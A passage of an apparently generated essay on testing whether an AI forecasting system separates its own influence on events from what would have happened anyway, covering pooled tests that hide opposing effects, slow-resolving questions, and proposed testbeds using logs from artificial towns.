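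Pooling all the questions can hide large effects. Suppose answers raise the chance of the predicted event by 0.20 for half of the questions and lower it by 0.20 for the rest. The average effect is zero, so a predictor that treats its answers as having no effect would pass a pooled test. Developers could catch the mistake by testing self-fulfilling forecasts, such as those of bank runs, separately from forecasts that prompt people to prevent the event. With 10,000 questions split evenly between the two groups and 10% of answers withheld, the standard error in each group would be about 0.02, so effects of 0.20 would be obvious. But developers would have to think of the right division in advance, and every further division leaves fewer questions in each group.

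Testing is harder when outcomes are slow. The outcomes for the medical systems in *Validation is not enough* arrived within hours, days or weeks, whereas an eighth-grader takes more than four years to graduate. If developers replace their predictor every year, a test on such a question will finish years after they retired the version being tested. They could test only questions that resolve quickly, but the results may not carry over to slower ones, because people have more time to react to a forecast about the next decade than to one about the next few days.

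The field studies are therefore useful here mainly for their methods. Their effect sizes are weak evidence of how people would react to an AI system's answer about a treaty. The checks on past events, late answers and artificial worlds transfer better, because they don't require repeated questions or long waits. These checks can show that a predictor confuses causes with evidence, but a predictor that passes them all may still be wrong about how real people respond.

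Apparently no one has published a test of whether a Scientist AI predictor can separate its own influence on events from what would have happened anyway. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is theoretical, but developers could begin testing without the complete system. They could train a small predictor on logs from artificial towns, including pairs of towns that can't be distinguished by their logs, and then move on to a real question that people in many places ask every week.
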